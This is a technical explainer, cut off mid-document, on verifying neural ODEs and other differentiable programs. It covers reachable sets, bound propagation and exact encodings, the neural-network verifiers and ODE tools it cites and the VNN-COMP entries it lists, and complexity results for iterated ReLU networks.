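# Reachability analysis of neural ODEs, and why most neural network verifiers cannot handle differentiable programs

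## What is a neural ODE, and what would it mean to verify one?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. A neural ODE treats the input as a starting point, moves it for a set time in the direction the network gives at each moment, and returns the point it reaches. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) reports that these models have started to appear in controllers for safety-critical physical systems and in classifiers that feed automated decisions.

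Verifying a neural ODE means proving that its behaviour has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Many tools can verify ordinary neural networks, but most require a layer graph, which is a finite, acyclic graph of known operations that stays the same for every input. Neural ODEs do not have this form, and neither do many other programs that people now train by gradient descent.

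### From residual networks to a differential equation

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, made the model popular, although Sayed and colleagues also credit work by Rico-Martínez and others from 1992. The starting point is the residual network, a common architecture in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + gₖ(xₖ)

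Here xₖ is the list of numbers that enters layer k, and gₖ is the small network inside that layer. Now read each correction as a short movement of the point x. Add more layers and make each movement shorter, and in the limit the jumps merge into continuous motion:

dx/dt = f(x(t), t, θ), x(0) = u

The vector u is the input, and θ is the trained weights. The output is x(T), the state at a chosen final time T. Finding x(T) is an initial value problem, in which the equation gives the rate of change and the input gives the starting value. Many neural ODEs leave out the direct dependence on time, so the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x). The function f is called the *vector field* because it assigns a direction and a speed to every state. The *flow*, often written Φ(t, u), maps a starting state u to the exact solution at time t.

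By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a neural ODE has exactly one solution from each starting point if f is continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state, which means that the change in f never exceeds a fixed multiple of the change in x. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) reviews this condition, which networks with tanh or sigmoid activations meet. Uniqueness also limits what the model can compute. Two solutions of dx/dt = f(x) that start at different points can never reach the same point at the same time, so a neural ODE on a line cannot swap the points −1 and 1. Augmented neural ODEs avoid this restriction by adding dimensions, which let paths go around each other.

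A two-variable example makes all this concrete:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − tanh(x₁)

The right-hand side is a very small neural network, with two tanh units plus a linear term that pulls the state towards zero. Close to zero, tanh(x) is nearly x, so the equation is nearly linear. Linear equations can be solved exactly with the matrix exponential. In the linear solution here, the state after time t has shrunk by a factor of e⁻ᵗ and rotated clockwise by t radians.

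### How a solver produces the output

For most vector fields no such formula exists, and a program called a solver has to approximate the solution. Euler's method is the simplest. It evaluates f at the current state, moves in a straight line for a short time δ, and repeats:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + δ f(xₖ₋₁)

Suppose the example starts at (0.1, 0.1) and runs to t = 1. A single Euler step of length 1 lands at about (0.0997, −0.0997), and ten steps of length 0.1 land at about (0.0498, −0.0164). A more accurate method with small steps gives (0.0509, −0.0110). Ten Euler steps come much closer to this than one does, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step length δ. An Euler step also has the same form as a residual layer, with δf as the correction, so ten steps are equivalent to a ten-layer residual network whose layers share weights. The software paper *DiffEqFlux.jl* (2019) introduces neural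 ODEs through this equivalence.

In practice, people mostly use better solvers. A Runge–Kutta method evaluates f several times within each step and combines the results into a more accurate update, as *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) describes. An adaptive solver also chooses the length of each step as it goes. Typically, it computes two approximations of different accuracy and uses their difference to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance set by the user, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. If the estimate is well below the tolerance, the next step can be longer.

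The amount of computation therefore depends on the input. The solver takes many short steps from a starting point in a region where the vector field bends sharply, but may need only a few long steps from another. *Opening the Blackbox* (2021) presents this variable depth as an advantage over residual networks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what "depth" means for such a model, so they count evaluations of f instead. In their experiment, the count rose during training. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* points out that the models often run slower than fixed-depth networks because nobody can control how many steps an adaptive solver will need.

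The exact flow of the equation can differ from the numbers the solver returns. Training adjusts the solver's output and affects the vector field only indirectly. *ResNet After All?* (2020) found that, on a synthetic classification task, the numerical solution did not always match the true one when the solver took large steps. A proof about the exact flow may therefore not cover the program that runs, and adaptive step sizes make it harder to establish whether it does.

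### A block in a classifier, or a model of a system

Neural ODEs have two main uses, and the difference matters for verification because the proof has to cover different things.

One use of a neural ODE is as a building block in a larger network. Chen and colleagues took a small residual network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and replaced its six residual blocks with one neural ODE. The new network had a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the residual network. In a model like this, ordinary layers first turn the image into a vector, the differential equation transforms the vector, and a last layer turns the result into scores for the ten digits. The final time is fixed before training, usually at T = 1, and the last layer uses only the state at that time.

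*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) defines a *general neural ODE*, or GNODE, as any sequence of layers in which at least one is a neural ODE and the rest are ordinary network layers. A GNODE may contain several neural ODEs with convolutional or fully connected layers between them. A neural ODE on its own is a GNODE with one layer. The definition also covers some control systems. If a neural network controls a machine whose motion follows a neural ODE, a fixed number of control steps in sequence forms a long GNODE.

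The other use is to model something that changes over time. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026), for example, the state can be an observed quantity such as the proportion of households living in concrete structures. The variable t now stands for real time, and the user chooses how far ahead to run the equation. The states between the start and the end also matter, because a modeled vehicle could pass through a wall and still end in a safe position.

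### The wider family of differentiable programs

Trained models can now contain other components besides solvers. Blondel and Roulet define differentiable programming as a paradigm in which software can automatically differentiate complex programs from end to end, including their control flow and data structures, so that gradient-based optimisation can tune their parameters. A *differentiable program* is a program that can be trained this way. It may contain loops, branches or solvers. An ordinary neural network is the simplest case.

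Some members of the family define their output by an equation instead of a sequence of steps. A fixed-point layer returns a vector w that satisfies w = g(w, λ), where λ is the layer's input. An optimisation layer returns the w that minimises some objective function. Blondel and Roulet treat both as implicit functions. In one of their examples, w is the solution of w⁵ + w³ + w = λ. The left side always increases with w, so every λ has exactly one real solution, but no general formula in roots gives it. A program has to search for it, for instance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Once the program has found w, the derivative is easy to compute as 1/(5w⁴ + 3w² + 1), so training can ignore the steps of the search. But a verifier that follows the computation operation by operation has to account for those steps, and their number can change with λ.

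Simulators can have the same structure as a neural ODE. Blondel and Roulet, for example, fit the growth and predation rates of a predator–prey equation to observed data by differentiating through its solution. The equation's right-hand side is a textbook formula rather than a neural network.

Differentiable programs can also contain explicit loops and branches. Abadi and Plotkin (2020), in *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, study a small language with conditionals and recursive functions, from which a programmer can build loops. They focus on tracing, which many machine-learning frameworks use to differentiate such code. The system runs the program on one input, records the operations along the branch taken, and differentiates the record. The trace is roughly a layer graph, but it describes only that run, and another input may take a different branch or repeat a loop more times.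 A trace is therefore enough to compute the gradient at one input, but a proof about a whole set of inputs must cover every path those inputs can take.

There is still a reason to study these programs together. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a single language can express a neural network, an image filter and a differential equation solver, even when a larger program combines them.

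### What a verifier has to show

A verification problem consists of a model, a set of inputs and a property that the outcomes must satisfy. Singh and colleagues call the input set the precondition and the set of allowed outcomes the postcondition. Verifying the model means proving that every input in the precondition produces an outcome in the postcondition.

Work on verifying neural ODEs focuses mainly on two properties. One is *robustness*. A model is robust at an image it classifies correctly if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. The input set is a box with one dimension per pixel, and the property to prove is that the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the box. Robustness is a local property, since proving it at one image does not prove it at others.

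The other is *safety*, which means the system never enters a forbidden region. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues study a car that uses adaptive cruise control to follow another car. The cars' initial positions and speeds can take any value within given ranges, and the distance between them must never fall below a safe distance that varies with speed.

Both properties concern the states that the model can get to. For a neural ODE with input set X, the *reachable set* at time T contains the final state of every solution that starts in X:

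R(X) = { Φ(T, u) : u in X }

The *reachable tube* is the union of the reachable sets at all times from 0 to T. Verifying a classifier requires the reachable set at T, propagated through any later layers, while verifying the cruise controller requires the whole tube.

If a tool could compute these sets exactly, verification would only require checking whether they overlap a forbidden region. Sayed and colleagues state without qualification that nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, although special cases exist, such as linear equations with simple input sets. Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. The property holds if this larger set avoids the forbidden region. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include real outcomes of the model or may lie entirely in the excess.

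A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. Over-approximation gives soundness, provided that the computed set contains every reachable state. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. A tool that computes only one over-approximation is not complete, since it can fail to prove a property that holds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reserve "complete" for a method whose computed set contains no unreachable states. This is a stricter demand, because a looser set is often enough to settle whether a property holds.

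In practice, a tool can return one of three answers, which Sayed and colleagues label SAFE, FALSIFIED and UNKNOWN. Their tool first tries a handful of inputs, including the corners and centre of the input set, to look for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it stops and returns FALSIFIED. Otherwise, it computes over-approximations, and it returns UNKNOWN if its budget runs out before it can determine whether the property holds.

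### The example as a verification problem

Suppose the input to the two-variable equation can lie anywhere in the box [−0.1, 0.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. What is the reachable set at t = 1?

The linear approximation gives a close answer. The square shrinks to e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its width and turns clockwise by one radian, about 57 degrees. The first coordinate of the final state is then roughly

x₁(1) ≈ 0.199 x₁(0) + 0.310 x₂(0)

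where the coefficients are e⁻¹cos 1 and e⁻¹sin 1. Both are positive, so the largest value comes from the corner (0.1, 0.1), and it is 0.0508. The accurate solver run on the full equation, from the same corner, gave 0.0509. Turning the plane by 90 degrees leaves the equation unchanged, so the second coordinate has the same range. The smallest upright box around the true reachable set therefore has a half-width of about 0.051.

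That box is already an over-approximation, because the reachable set is a tilted square and the upright box around it has almost twice its area. This loss of precision is harmless if it happens once, at the end, but it accumulates if a tool puts a new box around the set after every small time step. This is known as the wrapping effect.

The property that x₁ is at most 0.06 at t = 1 is true, with some margin. A sound tool whose box has a half-width of 0.055 proves it, but an equally sound tool whose box has a half-width of 0.07 must return UNKNOWN. The property that x₁ stays at or below 0.06 during the whole interval is false, because some inputs start at x₁ = 0.1. For the tube, the tightest upright box is the starting box itself. On its right-hand edge, where x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ is at most 0.1, the rate dx₁/dt is at most −0.1 + tanh(0.1), or about −0.0003, so solutions move inwards. By symmetry,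 they also move inwards on the other three edges, so no solution ever leaves the box.

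## Why do verifiers built for layered networks reject these models?

Most neural network verifiers break a network into simple operations, such as matrix multiplications and activation functions, and compute bounds on the output of each one. One neuron with a connection that bypasses it is enough to show how this works:

r = ReLU(x)
y = r − 0.5x

The ReLU function returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two lines together give y = 0.5|x|, so for x in [−2, 2] the true range of y is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that y never falls below −0.5.

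### Bounds, exact encodings and splits

*Interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper bound for the result of each operation. Here r lies in [0, 2] and −0.5x lies in [−1, 1], so y must lie in [−1, 3]. This result is sound but too loose to prove the property. The lower bound of −1 combines r = 0 with x = 2, but r is 2 when x is 2. The method allows this impossible combination because it bounds the two terms separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

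*Linear bound propagation* keeps that record. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. In a procedure called *back-substitution*, the verifier then replaces those neurons with their own linear bounds, and repeats this until the bounds depend only on the input.

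A ReLU whose input is never positive always returns zero, and one whose input is never negative returns its input unchanged. Neither needs any approximation. If the input can have either sign, the verifier needs a *relaxation*, which is a simpler region that contains the graph of the function. On [−2, 2], the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above any line λx with λ between 0 and 1:

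λx ≤ r ≤ 0.5x + 1

Substituting this into y = r − 0.5x gives

(λ − 0.5)x ≤ y ≤ 1

The x terms cancel in the upper bound, so it is 1 instead of 3. The lower bound depends on the slope λ. It is −1 for λ = 0 or λ = 1, which is no better than the interval result, but 0 for λ = 0.5, which proves the property. Some tools search for good slopes automatically. For example, α,β-CROWN does this with gradient ascent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's competition.

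Exact encodings avoid relaxation altogether. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe the same ReLU with one extra variable a, which is either 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ 2a, r ≤ x + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces r = 0 and x ≤ 0, while a = 1 forces r = x and x ≥ 0. Minimising r − 0.5x under these constraints gives the true minimum, 0. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can treat the two cases as a logical "or". This becomes difficult as the network grows, because n ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

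*Branch and bound* combines bounds that are quick to compute with case analysis. The verifier computes a bound and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem and bounds each part. In the example with λ = 0, a split at x = 0 is enough. On the left half the ReLU is zero and y = −0.5x, on the right half y = 0.5x, and both halves give [0, 1]. A verifier can split the input range, as here, or fix the sign of a neuron's input inside the network. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox built around this scheme, which lets users choose the search order, splitting rule and bounding method separately.

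A ReLU network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, so a verifier can be complete for these networks by splitting on those signs. PyRAT's developers, who also entered the competition, claim completeness only for this class. Tanh stays nonlinear however often a tool splits its range. α,β-CROWN can still split it to tighten the bounds, but the completeness argument doesn't apply. This matters for neural ODEs because their vector fields often use tanh or sigmoid.

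### What these methods take for granted

Back-substitution works from the output back to the input, so the computation graph cannot contain a cycle. Its depth must be known before the analysis starts. Every operation needs a relaxation or an exact encoding. All the inputs in the set must also go through the same operations, because otherwise one graph does not describe them all.

Many architectures satisfy these conditions. The library behind α,β-CROWN, auto_LiRPA, supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, Transformers and "general computation graphs". It handles functions including ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and the trigonometric functions. "General" refers to how the operations connect and does not cover arbitrary programs with loops whose number of iterations depends on the data.

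Control flow that depends on the input causes trouble for verifiers even without a differential equation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark called NN4Sys, which contains learned indexes for databases. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. The benchmark's proposers describe this "switch" as inconvenient or unsupported for verifiers, so they trained a single larger network to do the same job. Any proof therefore covers the larger network, not the original tree.

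### Where a neural ODE breaks the assumptions

Verifiers can usually handle the vector field. In the two-variable example, it contains only linear terms and two tanh units, and auto_LiRPA has rules for both. But the model outputs the flow Φ(T, u), which usually has no formula. To relax tanh, a tool can evaluate the function and its slope at chosen points and draw lines that provably stay on one side of the curve. To relax the flow, it would first have to solve the differential equation and then prove how the solution behaves between the points it has tried.

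Grönwall's inequality does bound the flow. If the vector field has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over time T. In the two-variable example, L is about 1.416 inside the starting box, and no solution leaves that box. The corners start about 0.141 from the origin, which is a stationary solution, so the inequality places every final state within about 0.58 of the origin. The corners actually end about 0.052 from it. The bound is sound but looser than the starting box itself, because it ignores that the vector field pulls states inwards. Reachability analysis obtains useful bounds by following the set of states through time.

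Exact encodings face a stricter limit. Consider a one-variable equation whose right-hand side is a ReLU plus a constant:

dx/dt = 1 + ReLU(x)

Start at a point u between −1 and 0 and run to T = 1. The state rises at speed 1 until it reaches zero at time −u, and then it grows exponentially for the remaining time, 1 + u. The final state is

x(1) = e^(1+u) − 1

The flow is a curve in u that no finite number of straight pieces can match exactly. The vector field consists of two straight pieces, so a mixed-integer linear program can encode it exactly, but it cannot encode the flow exactly. The flow is still easy to over-approximate, because the curve lies below the line between its endpoints and above any of its tangents.

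A verifier could instead analyse the solver, which does consist of ordinary arithmetic. An adaptive solver then brings its own difficulty. Zeqiri and colleagues give the usual rule for updating its step size h, where δ is the error estimate divided by the tolerance and p is the order of the method:

h ← h δ^(−1/p)

Suppose p = 5, the first step is h = 0.1, and δ ranges from 0.5 to 2 over the input set. For inputs with δ of at most 1, the solver accepts the step and moves to t = 0.1, and its next step size is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.115. For the other inputs, it rejects the step and stays at t = 0, with a new step size between 0.087 and 0.1. After another step, both the time and the step size vary continuously. The input set therefore produces a continuum of step sequences, which no finite list of layer graphs can cover. Zeqiri and colleagues conclude that no existing verification method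 for standard networks can handle this, so they change the solver to allow only a discrete set of step sizes.

The number of operations also varies from input to input. A limit on the number of steps would make the graph finite, but the solver would then have to test at each step whether it had reached time T. That test is a switch that depends on the state, the kind of operation that the NN4Sys proposers removed.

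A neural ODE can also pass the input check and still yield a misleading proof. If a developer traces one run with an adaptive solver, the trace contains only the steps the solver took for that input. A verifier may accept the trace as an ordinary layer graph and return a correct proof about it, even though the solver would take different steps for other inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, make the general point that the developer trains a network f, but verifiers prove properties of a translated network f*. With an adaptive solver, the two can differ in their number of operations as well as in rounding.

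A solver with a fixed number of equal steps avoids most of these problems, since a developer can write the steps out as layers.

### Which tools accepted a differential equation in 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared 15 tools in 2022 and found little overlap between those built for neural networks and those built for dynamical systems. ERAN, Marabou, nnenum, Reluplex and ReluVal verified neural networks but did not support differential equations. CORA and Flow\*, which came from research on dynamical systems, supported differential equations but not neural networks. JuliaReach handled networks, differential equations and control loops that combine the two. Only NNVODE, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' own tool, supported GNODEs, the models that chain neural ODE blocks with ordinary layers.

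The table lists what people had implemented. A neural ODE is an ordinary differential equation, so in theory any tool for differential equations might accept one, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran CORA, Flow\* and JuliaReach on neural ODEs after small changes. They thought that JuliaReach or another tool, Verisig, might handle some GNODEs with minor modifications if the ordinary layers were fully connected and smooth. However, a tool that supported differential equations did not always finish. In their comparison, Flow\* timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE.

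In NNVODE, the layered structure is little obstacle to handling neural ODEs. Its main loop goes through the model one layer at a time, calling a method for networks on ordinary layers and a method for differential equations on neural ODEs. Each call takes a set and returns a set, so the next layer does not depend on how the previous one produced its result. Extending a back-substitution tool to neural ODEs takes more work, because it needs bounds on the final state as functions of the starting state, and an output set alone does not preserve that relationship.

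### Formats and competitions in 2025 and 2026

A verifier usually receives the model in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, a format for stating constraints on inputs and outputs. VNN-COMP requires both formats.

Version 1 of the VNN-LIB specification language assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar, number types and a precise meaning, and allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and constraints on hidden layers. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2 specification.

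Neither version of VNN-LIB has notation for derivatives or differential equations, but a robustness property does not need any, because it constrains the input and the scores. VNN-LIB 2.0 treats the network only as a function with inputs and outputs of stated types. If the model took the time t as one more input, the constraint 0 ≤ t ≤ T could express safety over the whole reachable tube. The limitation is in the model file, because ONNX has no standard operator for the exact solution of a differential equation. A developer could in principle write a solver with ONNX's loop and branch operators.

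Adding such an operator would require a precise definition, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described even convolution in a single sentence. VNN-LIB 2.0 may offer a way around this, because Roy and colleagues define it against an abstract interface that requires a model format to specify, among other things, the mathematical function each model computes. They point out that formats other than ONNX could meet these requirements. A neural ODE format could specify the exact flow, which is unique under the Lipschitz condition.

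A competition would also need an agreed way to check counterexamples. In 2026, the organisers ran each one in a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. A counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs still earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. For neural ODEs, the choice of solver can easily change the output by more than this tolerance. In the two-variable example, ten Euler steps and an accurate solver differ by about 0.0011 in the first coordinate, eleven times the tolerance. The choice of solver could therefore determine whether an input violates the property.

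None of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 contains an ODE block. Kaulen and colleagues list mostly fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with some vision transformers and a power-grid model that uses trigonometric functions. The benchmark closest to a neural ODE is LSNC-ReLU, in which a small ReLU network approximates the motion of a two-dimensional quadrotor. The property to verify is Lyapunov stability, which requires a certain quantity to keep falling as the system moves. A verifier can check this state by state, without following a solution to a final time.

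The evidence for 2026 is less complete because it covers only the 14 benchmarks that the team behind a tool called ACT entered. Thirteen of these had already appeared in 2025, and the other concerns networks with certified training. An ODE block could still appear elsewhere in the competition.

Systems that evolve over time have their own competition. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2022) describe it in *ARCH-COMP22 AINNCS* as complementary to VNN-COMP because it covers the behaviour of dynamical systems that contain neural networks. Most of its entries pair a neural network controller with a machine whose equations come from physics.

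Neural network verifiers and tools for differential equations have overlapped more since 2022. CORA, which had no entry for neural networks in the 2022 table, competed in VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. NNV, the tool that NNVODE extends, also competed in both years, and its developers list neural ODEs among the models it supports. Two of the seven tools in the final 2025 ranking were therefore part of software that can also analyse differential equations, although the competition never tested this. Marabou placed in the top three in 2023 but does not appear in the tool lists for 2025 or 2026.

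ModelVerification.jl is a Julia toolbox presented at the verification conference CAV in 2025. Wei and colleagues list neural ODEs among the models it supports and note that α,β-CROWN does not support them. Their code example loads a network as a vector field, sets a time span of 1, and checks whether all inputs in a small two-dimensional box end inside a given safe box. A method called ODETaylor computes the reachable set. However, their evaluation covers only residual networks for images and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, so it doesn't show how large a neural ODE the tool can verify.

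It is also unclear whether ModelVerification.jl refines its answer for these models. The code example passes a rule for splitting the input set, but in their June 2026 comparison, Sayed and colleagues record no iterative refinement for neural ODEs in the toolbox. Of the ten tools and techniques they compare, only their own, TNODEV, has such a refinement loop. The comparison does not include α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum or Marabou.

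### What "cannot" means for each tool

A verifier may be unable to handle a neural ODE because its input format cannot represent one, because it has no rule for bounding one, or because its method could not work even with a suitable format and rule. Only the last is a mathematical obstacle. The table classifies the tools above by these reasons.

| Tool or method | What it can already analyse | What a neural ODE would need |
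|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Layer graphs with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | A model format and a relaxation of the flow |
| nnenum | ReLU networks | The same, plus a relaxation of tanh for smooth vector fields |
| Flow\* | Differential equations, written out one state variable at a time | A translation of the network into that form, and support for ordinary layers in a GNODE |
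| NNV | Networks, neural ODEs and GNODEs | Nothing in the tool itself, but the competition format has no neural ODE operator |
| ModelVerification.jl | Networks and, according to its developers, neural ODEs | Published results |
| Exact mixed-integer linear encoding | Piecewise-linear networks | Not possible in general, because the flow is usually curved |

A missing format is the easiest gap to close, and benchmark writers already work around format limits. VNN-LIB 1 had no trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark includes the trigonometric part of the property in the network instead. For Flow\*, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe a conversion that expands the network's matrix products into a separate equation for each state variable.

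Adding a missing relaxation takes research, since someone has to derive bounds and prove them sound. Developers also have a reason to reject an operation when they have no such proof, because VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and deducts nothing for "unknown".

Some tools need no relaxation because they only search for counterexamples. SobolBox, which competed in both years, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs and refines the most extreme ones by local optimisation. The same approach would work on a neural ODE with any solver, since it only has to run the model, and any counterexample would be genuine for that solver. But SobolBox's developers describe its "no violation" answers as high-confidence and unsound.

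## Is the problem itself hard, whatever tool is used?

Developers can add a missing file format or derive a missing relaxation, but whether any algorithm could verify these models quickly, or at all, is a question of complexity theory. The answer depends on whether the property concerns the solver's steps or the exact solution, how long the model runs, and how much error the user will accept.

### Ordinary ReLU networks are already hard

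*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is that input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

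The hardness comes from logic, because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if all three are false. It computes "a or b or c". Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so the property can rule them out. By combining such pieces, one can turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, into a question about a network.

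Sälzer and Lange closed a gap in the original proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). A violating input consists of real numbers, and it is useful as evidence only if it can be written down briefly. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and if these have rational coefficients and can be solved, they always have a reasonably short rational solution. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

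Unless P = NP, these results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not show how long a particular network will take to verify. Katz and colleagues warned that their algorithm would perform poorly in the worst case, but they used it to prove properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the system as 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The algorithm avoided checking most of a network's 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU input signs by postponing case splits and using bounds to deduce that many inputs could have only one sign.

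### What changes when one network runs repeatedly

A solver with fixed steps applies the same small network again and again. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study this repetition in its simplest form:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ)

Here N is a ReLU network of width 4, meaning that no hidden layer has more than four neurons. It takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four numbers. The problem is to decide whether some point in a given starting region can reach a given target region within T steps. Its complexity depends on T and on how T is written in the problem statement.

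| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | In the same class as ordinary ReLU networks |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| No limit | Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer for every network |

Complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem statement. A limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks to write in unary but ten digits in binary, so a short statement in binary can set an enormous step limit. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long.

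Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, had already proved undecidability for repeatedly applied ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, even from a single starting point. Siegelmann and Sontag proved similar results for recurrent networks in the 1990s. Bournez and colleagues obtain all three rows from one construction that works at width 4 and allows a box of starting points, so keeping a network narrow does not make it easy to verify.

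### How four numbers can simulate a computer

The proof uses Turing machines, theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape and can run any algorithm. For every Turing machine, Bournez and colleagues build a network that simulates the machine's steps when applied repeatedly, with the target region representing the machine's accepting state. An algorithm that could always decide whether the network reaches the target could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

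The network has to store a tape of bits in a single number. The construction writes that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. An ordinary binary fraction would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number. Reading its first bit would also require a jump at 1/2, and the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

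Numbers that start with the digit 1 now lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function can rise in the gap between them:

lead(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

For x = 55/64, lead(x) is 3, the first base-4 digit. Then 4x − lead(x) is 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the rest of the tape.

The first of the four coordinates holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position. The second holds the machine's internal state followed by the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. The fourth is needed because verification starts from a box of points, almost none of which represent a valid tape. From an invalid point, the network might reach the target for reasons unrelated to the machine. No continuous function can first map the box to valid tapes, except by sending every point to the same tape.

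So the network flags invalid points instead. Before each simulated step, it computes an error that is zero only if the leading digits and the machine state are valid, and it raises the fourth coordinate to at least that value. Suppose the first coordinate starts at 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit is 0, so the error is 1/2 and the fourth coordinate rises to 1/2. The fourth coordinate can never decrease, and the target requires it to be zero, so this point cannot reach the target.

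The simulation needs exact arithmetic, because each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 base-4 digits, so an ordinary computer would soon lose part of a long tape. Limiting the precision makes such problems decidable, but they can still be hard. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) proves that a bounded-precision version for piecewise-affine systems is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

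### From repeated networks to neural ODEs

Bournez and colleagues also claim that all three rows of the table hold for discretised neural ODEs in five dimensions. They rely on a correspondence that Duan and colleagues published in 2024 between network layers and the steps of a splitting method. A splitting method is a solver that divides the vector field into simpler parts and follows them one after another. The correspondence needs leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, and replacing the ReLUs with these requires the fifth dimension.

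The claim covers a narrow case, in which the vector field is piecewise affine and changes abruptly at whole-number times, and the solver takes steps of length 1. The claim is about the points this solver computes, which can be far from the exact solution.

The proof also leaves a conflict unresolved. The correspondence requires invertible weight matrices, so a leaky-ReLU layer never maps two different states to the same state. But the simulating network does merge states, for example when it clears its scratch coordinate.

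Euler's method gives the same hardness more directly. Take the vector field f(x) = N(x) − x, which is a ReLU network plus a linear term. An Euler step of length 1 is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (N(xₖ) − xₖ) = N(xₖ)

The solver now reproduces the repeated network exactly, using four dimensions and a time-independent vector field. All three rows of the table therefore apply to neural ODEs solved by Euler's method with unit steps. They do not carry over to the exact flow of the same equation, because its solutions can never merge.

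### Does this explain slow verification over long times?

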